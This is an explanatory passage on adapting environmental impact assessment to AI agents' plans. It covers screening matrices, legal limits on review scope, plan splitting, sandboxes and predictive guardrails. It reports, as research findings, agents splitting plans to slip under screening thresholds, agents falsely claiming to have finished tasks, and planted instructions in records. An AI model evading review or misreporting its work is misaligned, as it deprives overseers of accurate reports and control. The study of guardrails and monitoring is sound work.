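Once a plan reaches review, someone has to decide which effects to look for. Early environmental assessors had little guidance on this. According to a 1971 article in *Science*, the new American environmental law did not give agencies specific enough instructions to ensure a useful study. In response, four officials at the U.S. Geological Survey made a table of possible effects. *A Procedure for Evaluating Environmental Impact* (Leopold, Clarke and colleagues, 1971) lists 100 kinds of project action along the top and 88 features of the environment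 down the side. Each of the 8,800 cells stands for one possible effect of one action on one feature.

The assessor first ticks the actions that the project involves, usually about a dozen, then goes down each of those columns and marks the cells where a significant effect is likely. Each marked cell gets two scores from 1 to 10. Magnitude is the size of the change, which the assessor should estimate from facts. Importance is how much the change matters in that place, which is largely a value judgment. In one example, new bridges may erode a river's banks badly enough to score 6 for magnitude, but if the river already carries a lot of sediment without trouble, the importance may be only 1 or 2.

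Their preliminary trials suggested that a typical project needs 25 to 50 of the 8,800 cells. Here is a small version for the night deliveries, with invented scores. Each cell gives magnitude first, and a plus sign marks a benefit.

| | Driving past homes at night | Unloading at night | Fewer lorries by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' sleep | 7 / 9 | 5 / 9 | |
| Road safety | 2 / 7 | | +4 / 7 |
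| Staff health | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 | |
| Air quality | | | +2 / 4 |

Leopold and colleagues warned that no two cells in a table are equivalent, so the scores shouldn't be added up. A 7 for noise, for example, can't be equated with a 7 for road safety. The assessor can instead fill in a second table for another plan and compare matching cells. A 5 a.m. start might lower the noise score from 7 to 3.

The list makes people consider effects they would otherwise forget. A manager who thinks mainly about fuel still has to look at the row for sleep, and if it is left blank, other people can see that and ask about it. But the table doesn't prompt anyone to consider effects outside its rows and columns. If the lorries leave after midnight, workers at the depot have to load them in the evening, and people live near the depot too. The table has no column for loading, so the assessment leaves out the effect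 on those people's evenings, however carefully the assessor scores the rest. Leopold and colleagues acknowledged that even their large table might be incomplete and designed it so that users could add to it, but users can add only the effects they think of.

Their advice to mark only first-order effects avoids counting the same harm several times, but it has a similar drawback. The assessor marks a cell for lost sleep but not for the car accident a tired resident has the next morning. The importance score is supposed to reflect such consequences, but they are easy to miss in a single number.

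A language model could fill in all 8,800 cells in minutes, which no team in 1971 would have attempted. The longer list would include more of the real effects, but someone would still have to remove the false ones. If 50 cells matter and the model wrongly marks 2% of the other 8,750, reviewers get 175 false entries mixed in with at most 50 real ones.

### How far to follow the consequences

The example of the tired driver raises the question of where a review should stop. The US Supreme Court ruled on this for environmental reviews in 2025. Seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new rail lines, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court rejected the statement because the board had paid too little attention to the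 extra drilling at one end of the oil's journey and the extra refining at the other.

The Board argued that railways must carry whatever goods customers bring, and that it had no control over where the oil went or how people used it, according to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the Board on 29 May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

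Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight, held that the review had to cover the railway but could leave out the wells and refineries, because those were separate projects that other people would start and the Board had no power to regulate. He accepted that their effects might be foreseeable but did not think this made the Board responsible for them. He also worried about delay, noting in the opinion (reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*) that construction had still not begun more than three years after the Board approved the line. He thought long reviews make projects more expensive and stop some from starting.

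An effect can fall within the review even if it happens far from the project. Kavanaugh's example was soil that washes off a building site and harms fish many miles away. Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven Counties Decision* (2025) reads the opinion as distinguishing between effects that follow directly from the project and effects that depend on what other people do next.

Critics think the Court drew this line in the wrong place. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) points out that the law on accidents and injuries often holds people responsible for what others foreseeably do next. A landlord who refuses to fix a tenant's lock may have to pay for the burglary. An agency risks much less, since it only has to write the consequences down, so it is odd to expect less foresight from it. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law*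 (2025) adds that if the Board had rejected the railway, the Court would have let owners of oil rights sue over their losses, which depend on the same chain of events.

Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, applies such a limit to Keystone XL, a proposed oil pipeline from Canada that the State Department studied. The department could have left out the emissions from burning the fuel, about 61% to 79% of the oil's lifetime total, because it had no authority over the people who burned it.

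Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result for a narrower reason. In her view, an agency has to consider an effect only if the agency could act on what it learns.

These tests differ on whether to count the drivers' layoffs when the haulage firm loses its supermarket contract. Kavanaugh's reasoning would exclude them because another company decides on them. A foreseeability test would include them. Sotomayor's test would too, because the supermarket chain could give the firm six months' notice or phase out the contract. Her test suits an agent's review best, since the review is meant to improve the plan. But the chain should not be the only one to say what it can change, because it would conclude that it can change very little.

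Every test needs a limit, because a chain of events becomes less likely as it gets longer. If each of four links has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of happening. A reviewer might reasonably ignore a mild harm at the end of that chain but still investigate a fatal one.

American law has moved towards the narrower view. In September 2025 a federal appeals court held that *Seven County* had overturned the court's earlier rule requiring regulators to study the emissions from burning the gas a pipeline carries, as Paterson reports. Agencies can still choose to look further. The Senate's permitting bill, as introduced, proposed giving the lead agency more say over which foreseeable effects within its jurisdiction to study. Senators passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 in November 2026 and sent it to the House, according to the Associated Press'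 *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026). The EU's 2014 revision is broader because it calls for developers to describe indirect, secondary and cumulative effects as well as direct ones.

### Splitting a plan

Where a plan begins and ends matters as much as how far reviewers trace its effects. Under the rule that sends any plan with more than 25 lorries to review, reviewers see the 120-lorry plan. If the agent splits it into twelve plans of ten lorries each, they see none of them, even though the residents get the same 120 lorries.

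Agents often divide a long task into smaller ones, perhaps one for each store or each night of the week. A screening rule that checks only the pieces never checks the whole task, even if nobody meant to avoid screening. An agent that has learned which plans pass could also split them on purpose.

Environmental lawyers call this segmentation. A highway agency might build a road in several short phases, each too small to need a full study. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court left room to stop this by allowing that projects close together in time and place may be one project. Its example was an earlier case about a ski resort, in which the review also covered the houses that would follow. But Legal Planet notes that those houses would have stood on private land under state and local control, so the example fits poorly with a rule that limits review to what the agency itself has authority over.

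Small plans also look more harmless if each reviewer takes the street as it is now for the baseline. When identical lorries are the only source of noise, going from *m* to *n* of them raises the average level by 10 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*) decibels:

| Change in lorries per night | Rise in average noise |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 (second plan) | 3.0 dB |
| 50 to 60 (sixth plan) | 0.8 dB |
| 110 to 120 (twelfth plan) | 0.4 dB |
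| 10 to 120 (second to twelfth together) | 10.8 dB |

Few people would notice a rise of 0.4 decibels, but a rise of 10 decibels makes a street sound about twice as loud. If plans are judged by the rise in decibels, the next ten lorries become easier to approve as the street gets noisier.

A running total solves much of the problem. If the rule counts all the lorries the chain has moved to the night, the third plan brings the total to 30 and triggers a review. The reviewers should then compare all 30 with the original timetable, not just the latest ten. The count should not expire. If it covers only the past 30 days, an agent can submit a plan for ten lorries every three weeks and complete the move in 33 weeks without the total ever exceeding 20.

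### Many agents, each below the threshold

A running total for one chain doesn't help when the lorries belong to several firms. Suppose twelve firms with shops along the road each have an agent, and each agent moves ten deliveries to the night. No firm has split anything and every total is well under 25, but the street still gets 120 lorries at night. This is a cumulative effect, a harm produced by many small actions.

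In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called the general problem the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was the railway that served Ithaca, New York. Travellers chose a car, bus or plane one trip at a time until the passenger trains stopped running. The town lost the transport that was most reliable in bad weather, although nobody had chosen that outcome. In 1982 the ecologist William Odum applied the idea to the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, where almost half of the marshland disappeared through hundreds of separate decisions about small plots.

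AI agents may make such coincidences more common. Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned in a 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that agents built on the same models can fail in the same way at the same time. Twelve agents with the same model and traffic data could easily choose the same quiet hour for their lorries, and the roads would then be busy.

For decades, American regulations told agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. In 2018 a federal judge relied on this kind of reasoning when he ordered a study of the combined emissions of Keystone XL and a second pipeline. The White House withdrew the regulations in 2025. Paterson argues that the *Seven County* decision also tends to limit the study of combined effects, because an agency that regulates one of two pipelines need not study both.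 He fears that agencies will now divide effects by jurisdiction, as developers once divided roads into phases.

A firm's own reviewers are in a similar position. They can see ten lorries, but they have no access to the other eleven timetables and could not change them anyway.

One remedy is to review a whole programme instead of each plan. The town council could study night deliveries on the road once and set a limit of, say, 24 lorries a night for all firms together. An agent planning ten deliveries would then only need to check whether ten places are left, which takes almost no time. A directive the EU adopted in 2001 requires assessments of many public plans and programmes. American agencies can also rely on one broad study for many later projects. The Senate bill proposed letting them wait ten years instead of five before looking at the study again, unless there was important new information,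 according to the National Law Review.

This corrects the arithmetic by counting all the lorries against one limit, and it makes each later review less work. But the council needs power over every firm, and the firms have to report timetables that they may prefer to hide from competitors. The limit also gives firms a reason to compete for places. If places go to whoever asks first, two firms get ten each, the third gets four and the other nine get none.

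Effects can add up across programmes too. A limit on deliveries leaves out the refuse lorries, the roadworks and the bar that stays open until three, although residents hear them all. The council could limit noise instead, but it would have to measure the noise and decide whose share to cut. A programme also covers only the kinds of plan it was written for. The chain's first drone deliveries would not count towards the lorry limit, so they still need their own review.

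## Simulate the plan before it runs

Once the reviewers know which effects to cover, the next step is to find out what the plan would do. The most direct way is to run it somewhere harmless and watch, either in a copy of the real computer system or in an imitation that a language model generates as the plan runs. It takes less effort to have a model predict the problems without running the plan. All of these methods deal mainly with what happens on computers. Effects on noise, sleep and traffic need other kinds of model, which the next section covers.

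### Running the plan in a copy

A sandbox can contain an agent's software, and engineers can also use one for rehearsals. For the night deliveries, a rehearsal takes five steps:

1. Copy the scheduling system as it stands, including the timetable, the drivers' shifts and the software that connects them.
2. Replace the copy's links to the outside world with dummies, so that an email to a driver ends up in a file.
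3. Move the deliveries in the copy.
4. List everything that changed and check each change against the rules.
5. Throw the copy away. If the changes were acceptable, let the agent make them in the real system.

The rehearsal needs the full state of the system and the exact actions, but nobody has to guess how the software will respond. A copy is therefore good at revealing effects that the plan doesn't mention. For example, moving a delivery might automatically cancel a driver's day shift, and the engineers would find 40 cancellation emails in the file.

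The copy can't show anything that happens outside the system. It shows the 120 new times in the timetable, but not what will happen on the street. The dummy mail server accepts the emails, but the simulation won't reveal that a driver looks after his children at night. The copy also goes out of date. If a store manager edits the real timetable an hour later, the agent will start from a state that the simulation didn't test.

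Rehearsing one action at a time can also miss problems in the plan as a whole. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents doing simulated office work. Before an action took effect, they ran it in a separate copy of the agent's environment, checked the result against the task's rules and gave the agent the findings. Agents built on three language models still broke rules, scoring 73.8, 82.4 and 84.7 out of 100 for keeping to limits on tools, data and information. A correct result for one action did not stop the agent from making a bad decision later. The supermarket chain would do better to rehearse all 120 changes together in a single copy, which might reveal nine lorries waiting for one loading bay at 3 a.m.

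### Having a language model play the tools

An organisation can't always copy the systems its agent uses. The supermarket chain, for example, can't duplicate a haulage firm's booking site. Building a test version of every tool an agent might use also takes a lot of engineering.

ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools. When the agent sends a request, such as booking a driver for 2 a.m., the model reads the booking tool's description and writes a reply the tool might have given. No driver is booked, but the agent continues as if the booking had gone through, and researchers can watch what it does next.

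*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea on a large scale. One language model writes a task, another invents the tools for it, and a third plays the agent. A simulator replaces real tools, producing each reply from the tool's description, the details of the request and everything that has happened so far. Another model reviews the runs and rejects any that are incomplete or don't contain the intended risk. The process produced 75,180 examples for training a safety system.

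A simulator of this kind can stand in for people as well as for tools that don't exist yet. It could write the reply of the driver with children, which a copy of the scheduling system can't do. But that reply is only a plausible guess, and so is any fact the simulator hasn't been given. If the agent asks how many lorries store 12 can unload at once, and nobody has supplied the number, the simulator has to invent one. The plan may then pass the rehearsal with room for six lorries when the real store has room for two. The simulator would also leave out the automatic cancellation of day shifts unless the tool's description mentions it, because that effect comes from the software's code.

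Invented facts do little damage in training data, which can describe any store, but they matter much more in a review of one particular plan. Xiong and colleagues' examples also can't show how common a risk is, because the reviewer kept only those that matched the risk they were meant to illustrate.

### Predicting risk without a run

A world model predicts the state of the world after an action. A guardrail, here meaning software that checks an agent's actions, can use such a model to look for danger without running anything. Zhao and colleagues write the prediction in a general form that fits most of these systems:

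$$W(x_t, a_t, \mathcal{P}; h) = (\hat{y}_{t,h},\ \hat{V}_{t,h},\ \hat{e}_{t,h})$$

The hats mark predictions. In the right-hand column below, the town has a limit on night deliveries.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the night deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| x_t | Context: what the agent has seen and done so far | The present timetable and the route |
| a_t | The proposed action | Move 120 deliveries to the night |
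| P | The rules (policies) | At most 24 lorries a night past homes |
| h | The horizon | 1, the proposed action itself |
| ŷ | Whether there is a risk | Yes |
| V̂ | The rules that the action would break | The limit of 24 lorries |
| ê | The reason | The route passes 600 homes, and 120 lorries would use it |

Finding risks in a simulation depends heavily on the rules. If the town had no limit and nobody had written a rule about noise, the model could predict every lorry correctly and still report no risk. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in its own system, which misjudged harmless and dangerous situations when the safety rules were vague.

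The horizon is measured in the agent's actions rather than in hours. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes it with people's names still in it, and then confirms that it is done. A perfect forecast made before the first action would be "no risk" at horizons 1 and 2, "risk" at 3 and "no risk" at 4. Counting actions suits office work, where the harm usually happens at the moment of an action. It is a poor fit for the lorries, because the agent's last action is to save the timetable, before any lorry has left the depot. The forecast for that one action would have to cover all the nights that follow.

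### Four guardrails that look ahead

Researchers published at least four guardrails of this kind in 2026. They differ in what they predict and in what happens when the predicted outcome is bad.

**SafePred** monitors agents that operate a computer through its screen. At each step, a language model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. The model forecasts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including anything irreversible. It then lists the rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives the explanation and has to revise its action and its plan. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent setting up a programming project proposes to upgrade the computer's own version of Python. The upgrade would let the project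 run but break other programs that depend on the old version.

They chose a general long-term forecast over a step-by-step simulation because errors build up from one simulated step to the next and because an attacker or another program may change the situation at any point.

**JANUS** is a method for training a guardrail, and Xiong and colleagues call the resulting model Vanguard. It first writes a summary of how the agent's run will probably continue. It then reads its own summary along with the run so far and gives a verdict. During training, each summary S earns this reward:

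$$r = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S, s) + \lambda u$$

Sim(S, s) measures how closely the summary matches s, a description of what actually happened next, and u measures how often the model reaches the right verdict after reading the summary. The best balance between the two was λ = 0.5. Compared with that setting, rewarding only the match let unsafe behaviour through about twice as often (14.5% of test cases instead of 7.2%, averaged over three tests), and agents completed 35% of harmless tasks instead of 68%. Rewarding only u was almost as bad.

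**SafeMCP** (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) works on the server that supplies an agent with its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting the two. It uses a model trained to predict the next state and label it safe, unsafe or critical, partly on data made with ToolEmu's tools. In a critical state, nothing is wrong yet but at least one available action could lead to disaster, so the server withholds the tools that would allow it. For example, an agent that needs to let some traffic through a firewall might switch the whole firewall off. If the server withholds the tool for doing that, the agent has to open the one port it needs. A second check blocks any action that would lead straight to an unsafe state.

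In theory, the agent should receive only this set of actions:

$$\Phi^* = \{a \in \mathcal{A} \mid P(s' \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, a) = 0\}$$

These are the actions with no chance of leading from the present state s to an unsafe next state s′. A trained model can only estimate that chance, and hardly any action in a town has zero chance of harming someone. The method also works only if the harm comes from a separate tool that can be withheld. The supermarket's agent uses the same scheduling tool for good and bad timetables, so it couldn't do its task without that tool.

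**DreamGuard** (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to check an agent's actions before they run. At run time, each step is converted into numbers, and no other text is used. The network keeps a fixed-length numerical summary of the run, predicts how the proposed action will change it, and produces two scores. One is for immediate danger and the other is for danger that is building up, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests. However, DreamGuard gives neither the rule at stake nor a reason, so a person can't check its judgment or tell the agent what to change.

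| Guardrail | After a bad forecast | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred | The agent revises its action and plan | Tasks that kept to the rules rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on one test and from 54.8% to 97.6% on another |
| JANUS | The guardrail blocks the action | Unsafe behaviour fell from 39.7% to 7.1% of cases, averaged over four tests |
| SafeMCP | The server withholds tools or blocks the action | Lower risk on three tests, while agents remained useful |
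| DreamGuard | The guardrail pauses or blocks the action | It flagged 74% to 96% of harmful runs and 4% to 29% of harmless ones |

These results don't show which system is best, because the researchers used different tests and measured different things. SafePred's 99.0% is higher than DreamGuard's 74%, but agents with no guardrail already followed the rules in 87.0% of SafePred's tasks. When Lin and colleagues ran SafePred on their own four tests, it flagged only 15% to 38% of the harmful runs. That result is poor, but it comes from a rival team using tests that SafePred's developers did not choose.

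The evidence for long-range foresight is also weaker than the descriptions suggest. Chen and colleagues selected 44 tasks with delayed risks. Agents without a guardrail followed the rules in 41 of them, and agents with SafePred did so in all 44. Agents with a general safety instruction in their prompt also followed the rules in all 44, but completed only one of the tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain few delayed or cumulative harms, which are the harms these systems are meant to predict.

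Early warnings are harder to give than late ones. When Xiong and colleagues let Vanguard see only the first quarter of each run, it let unsafe behaviour through in 28.0% of cases, compared with 7.2% when it could see the whole run up to each action. On one of DreamGuard's tests, the system flagged 77% of harmful runs but gave its first warning before the harmful step in only 35%. A last-minute warning still prevents the harmful action, since both systems check each action before it takes effect. But by then the agent may have told the drivers about their new shifts, and stopping halfway can have side effects of its own.

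### Advisory and binding forecasts

Zhao and colleagues examined whether and how forecasts of this kind make agents safer. They compared three settings. In the first, the agent received no forecast. In the second, the advisory setting, it could consult a world model before acting and was free to ignore the answer. In the third, the binding setting, a gate checked each eligible action and blocked it if the forecast was bad, and the agent had to propose something else.

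The experiments used two environments. HarnessAudit has office tasks with limits on which tools and records the agent may use and where information may go. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. Each of four language models acted as both the agent and its own forecaster. The office figures below are safety scores out of 100, and the household figures are the percentage of tasks the agent completed with safety confirmed.

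| Model | Office: none | Office: advisory | Office: binding | Home: none | Home: advisory | Home: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Advice made little difference, and in the office it lowered the safety score for two of the four models. Binding checks raised the office score for every model, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, but three completed less of their work, including GLM-5.3-Flash, which lost 8.4 points on task completion. In the household, binding checks helped Gemini-3.7-Flash a great deal but did not help the other three.

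Zhao and colleagues conclude that giving forecasts more influence doesn't reliably make agents safer. The table supports that in general, but the conclusion slightly understates the benefit of binding checks, which improved safety in the office every time.

Small differences in the table mean very little. In the household runs, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model, yet its result fell from 27.5% to 22.0% in the advisory setting. Forecasts can't have caused this drop, so it came from chance or from the mere offer of the tool. Scores also varied without forecasts in the office, where three sets of runs with Qwen3.5-27B gave 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8.

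Across all four models, the agents consulted the world model in only 25% to 47% of office runs and at most 16% of household runs. After consulting it in the office, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but they corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of the cases the researchers counted. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), an earlier paper that Zhao and colleagues cite, Cheng Qian and colleagues similarly found that agents given a world model as a tool may rarely call it or may misinterpret its predictions, and that forcing them to simulate did not consistently help.

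Binding checks are expensive. Language models process text in small units called tokens, which largely determine what a run costs.

| Tokens per task | Office | Household |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 134,711 | 44,681 |
| Advisory | 288,096 | 45,675 |
| Binding | 850,448 | 140,806 |
| Binding compared with no forecast | 6.31 times | 3.15 times |

Token use is high because the forecaster rereads the history and the rules for every check, and each blocked action leads to a new proposal and another check. Chen and colleagues reported a smaller increase for SafePred, to 1.9 times the tokens, although tasks took about three times as long. Increases like these are a good reason to screen plans first and forecast only those that need it.

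### How far ahead the forecasts work

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately from the agents' behaviour. They gave seven models the first part of recorded runs and asked them to predict risk up to six actions ahead in the office and three in the household. Several models missed far more of the harmful actions when predicting beyond the first step, though their overall accuracy often hardly changed.

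A model can have high accuracy but low recall, the share of harmful actions it finds, because most actions are harmless. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions are harmful. A model that finds 40 of them and raises no false alarms is right about 990 actions, so its accuracy is 99% and its recall is 80%. If it finds only 10, its accuracy is still 96%, but its recall is only 20%. Choosing a forecaster by accuracy may therefore favour one that is mainly good at recognising harmless actions.

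Simulating the intermediate steps did not reliably help. At six steps ahead, with the full rules available, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate when it predicted each step in turn than when it judged the sixth step directly, but it also missed more of the harm. The decline did not occur in every model. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly steady recall when it judged the later steps directly.

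The forecasters in this test had to predict both the agent's next actions and the harm that would follow. A reviewer with a complete written plan already knows the next actions, so the decline may be smaller in an impact review. The reviewer still has to predict each action's effects, and the agent may depart from its plan.

### Whether the content of a forecast matters

If a guardrail improves safety because it predicts harm correctly, then spoiling its predictions should remove the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tried this in the binding office setting. In one version, they replaced the forecaster's explanation with unrelated text, along the lines of a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another they reversed the whole forecast, so that "risky" became "safe" and the reverse. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

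| Forecast | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The safety gain grew when the agent received an irrelevant explanation. The forecasts could still improve safety because the researchers changed only what the agent read. The gate kept the forecaster's original verdict and could still block actions judged risky. This blocking was enough for the agent to score well on safety without understanding the danger. A relevant explanation seems to have helped it finish the job. Completion fell by 10.5 points without any explanation, probably because an agent told only "no" has to guess what to change.

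With the forecast reversed, the gate blocked the actions that the forecaster considered harmless, which are most of them, and let the risky ones through. The safety score still rose, probably because an agent that can hardly do anything has few chances to break a rule. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the safety score was a perfect 100 and the completion score was 4.7. A safety score is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's quality unless the developer also reports how much work the agent completed.

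The models reacted differently. Replacing the normal explanation with an irrelevant one lowered both of Gemini-3.7-Flash's scores, so that agent apparently did use the normal explanation.

Forecasts can also improve a verdict when the same model makes both. When Xiong and colleagues removed Vanguard's summary of the future, unsafe behaviour got through in 12.3% of cases, up from 7.2%. When they supplied a summary of what actually happened next, the figure fell to 5.2%. No real guardrail can have that summary, but the comparison shows that Vanguard's verdicts depend on the quality of the forecast.

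One of Zhao and colleagues' recorded runs shows how a correct forecast can still fail to prevent harm. A household agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The forecaster flagged the danger, the gate blocked the action, and the agent received feedback to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch, and the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecaster still identified the strip as live but gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, partly on the grounds that careful pouring could manage the hazard. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

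In another run, an agent was about to submit a compliance report and asked for a forecast because the filing was irreversible. The forecaster found no risk, which the agent treated as confirmation. It filed the report, and the test's evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. The agent might have made the same mistake without the forecast, but the incorrect forecast gave it a reason not to check again.

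### Rehearsals in a tidy world

A rehearsal can also mislead because nothing goes wrong in it. In a fresh copy of the scheduling system, every tool works and nobody interrupts. Lia and Dipta (2026) measured how much such disruptions matter in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. Their test, Backdrop, starts with 618 tasks in nine simulated apps, including email and payments. For each task, they built a clean version, versions with one everyday hazard, and a version with all the hazards that fit the task.

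There are four kinds of hazard: someone other than the user asks to change the task, a record contains instructions unrelated to the task, a request would take the agent into an app the task doesn't involve, or a tool returns an error without showing whether the change went through. The correct result is the same in every version of a task, so any drop in success comes from the surroundings.

Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% in the clean versions to 31.3% with all the hazards present. Claude Fable 5.1, the most successful model in the clean versions, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in the clean versions and first with the hazards present, so a company that tests only on clean versions can also choose the wrong model.

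The requests from other people caused the most failures. On their own, they made the average model fail 42.2% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, compared with 9.7% for instructions hidden in records. Agents seem to have become fairly suspicious of planted text but still comply with a person who sounds entitled to ask.

Lia and Dipta studied agents at work and did not test rehearsals, so their results apply to an impact review only by inference. The inference is small, because they also counted irreversible effects outside the task's scope, which an impact review looks for. These occurred in 1.5% of the clean runs and 20.0% of the runs with all the hazards, so a reviewer who watched only clean runs would conclude that they are rare.

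The share of runs in which an agent falsely claimed to have finished a task or done something else also rose, from 27.4% to 61.4%. Whoever runs the rehearsal should therefore compare the system before and after the run rather than rely on the agent's account.

Every run in the hardest versions contained all the hazards that fit the task, so these figures aren't estimates for an ordinary working day. The results also depend on how the researchers placed the hazards. For example, planted text reduced the agents' successes by 3.6% when it arrived in an email and by 24.3% when it arrived in a text message.

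For the night deliveries, the engineers could make the scheduling tool time out just after it has saved the changes. If the agent repeats the request without checking, the stores may get every delivery twice, bringing 240 lorries to the street. The engineers should test hazards together as well as one at a time, because up to 18.9% of the failures in Backdrop's hardest versions did not occur in any of the matching runs with a single hazard.

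## Forecast effects on people and the environment

Forecasting what the night deliveries will do outside the scheduling system requires a model of the street and the people who live on it. Environmental assessors make forecasts of this kind, and a few researchers have compared them with what later happened, with mixed results.

### Forecasting a physical effect

To forecast a physical effect, assessors measure existing conditions, trace the path from the source to the people it may affect, model how large the effect will be when it reaches them, and judge whether it is significant. Lorry noise is a good example because the arithmetic is short. The figures for the lorries are invented.

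The assessor first puts sound meters outside some of the 600 homes for at least a week, since one windy night or one party can distort the readings. Suppose the average level between midnight and 4 a.m. is 45 decibels beside the road, 42 in the side streets, and 40 behind the buildings that face the road. These levels can be the baseline if nothing else is about to change. If a bypass opens next spring, the assessor also has to forecast how quiet the road would become without the lorries.

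The next step is to trace how the noise reaches people. Engines and tyres make noise along the road, and reversing alarms and rolling metal cages make noise in the store's yard. The sound spreads out, weakens behind buildings, and passes through a window to somebody who may be asleep. Writing down this path shows what else needs checking. For example, a closed window keeps out far more sound than an open one, so a forecast that assumes closed windows will be too low for July, when people often leave them open.

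Few assessors seem to write down how a project's effects would reach people or the environment. Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, examined 68 impact statements from seven jurisdictions, including California, Brazil and New Zealand. Only three of the statements documented using a model that linked sources to the things they affect when choosing which impacts to study.

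To model the size of the effect, the assessor can start with one lorry. Its sound exposure level, L_E, is the level that would result if all the sound energy from one pass arrived within a single second. If N lorries pass in T seconds, the average level is:

$$L_{avg} = L_E + 10\log_{10} N - 10\log_{10} T$$

Suppose L_E is 85 decibels at 10 metres from the road. With 120 lorries in four hours (14,400 seconds), the average is 85 + 20.8 − 41.6, or 64.2 decibels. For steady traffic, the average falls by about 3 decibels each time the distance doubles, so at 50 metres it is 7 decibels lower. A row of buildings in between might reduce it by another 10 decibels. The assessor then combines the lorry noise with the existing noise by converting both levels to energy, adding them, and converting the total back to decibels.

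| Homes | Now | Lorries alone | Together | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 beside the road, 10 m away | 45 dB | 64.2 dB | 64.3 dB | 19.3 dB |
| 250 in side streets, 50 m away | 42 dB | 57.2 dB | 57.3 dB | 15.3 dB |
| 150 behind other buildings, 50 m away | 40 dB | 47.2 dB | 48.0 dB | 8.0 dB |

Perceived loudness doubles every 10 decibels, so the road would sound nearly four times as loud to the people living beside it. If the lorries return the same way, they make 240 passes and their noise rises by another 3 decibels.

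Judging significance requires a standard. Suppose the town considers night-time noise above 55 decibels outside a home significant. The first two groups, 450 homes in all, are over that limit. But if the assessor averages the lorry noise over an eight-hour night instead of the four hours when the lorries run, the average falls by 3 decibels and the 250 homes in the side streets drop just below the limit, even though the residents hear the same noise.

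The average noise level may also be the wrong thing to measure, because individual lorries wake people. If each passing lorry has a 1% chance of waking a given person beside the road, 120 lorries cause 1.2 extra awakenings per person per night. Cutting the lorries to 24 lowers the average by only 7 decibels, which leaves the road above the town's limit, but it cuts the extra awakenings by 80%. An assessor who looks only at the average would undervalue that change to the plan.

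Errors in the inputs can matter as much as the choice of measure. If a lorry's true exposure level is 88 decibels instead of 85, the effect on the forecast is the same as doubling the number of lorries. Measuring the street again after deliveries start could reveal the mistake, but assessors rarely get to do this. Ann Joyner, a planning consultant quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (2000), said that her profession uses formulas to decide how far waste sites should be from homes because of noise, dust and traffic, but that consultants seldom go back to check whether the formulas were right, and most projects don't pay for it.

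### Forecasting social effects

Social impact assessment is the study of how a project will change people's lives, including their work, housing, health, public services and relationships. The assessor finds out who lives in the area, asks them what they value and fear, forecasts the changes for each group, and looks for ways to reduce harm. The basic steps are the same as in a noise forecast, but social changes are much harder to model.

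One reason is that people's reactions depend on more than the size of the effect. A level of 64 decibels might lead to three complaints or 300, depending on whether the chain warned residents, whether they had any choice, and what they already think of the store. Publishing a forecast can also change how people react, though it doesn't change sound levels. If the chain publishes an estimate of 20 complaints a month, angry residents may organise and send 200.

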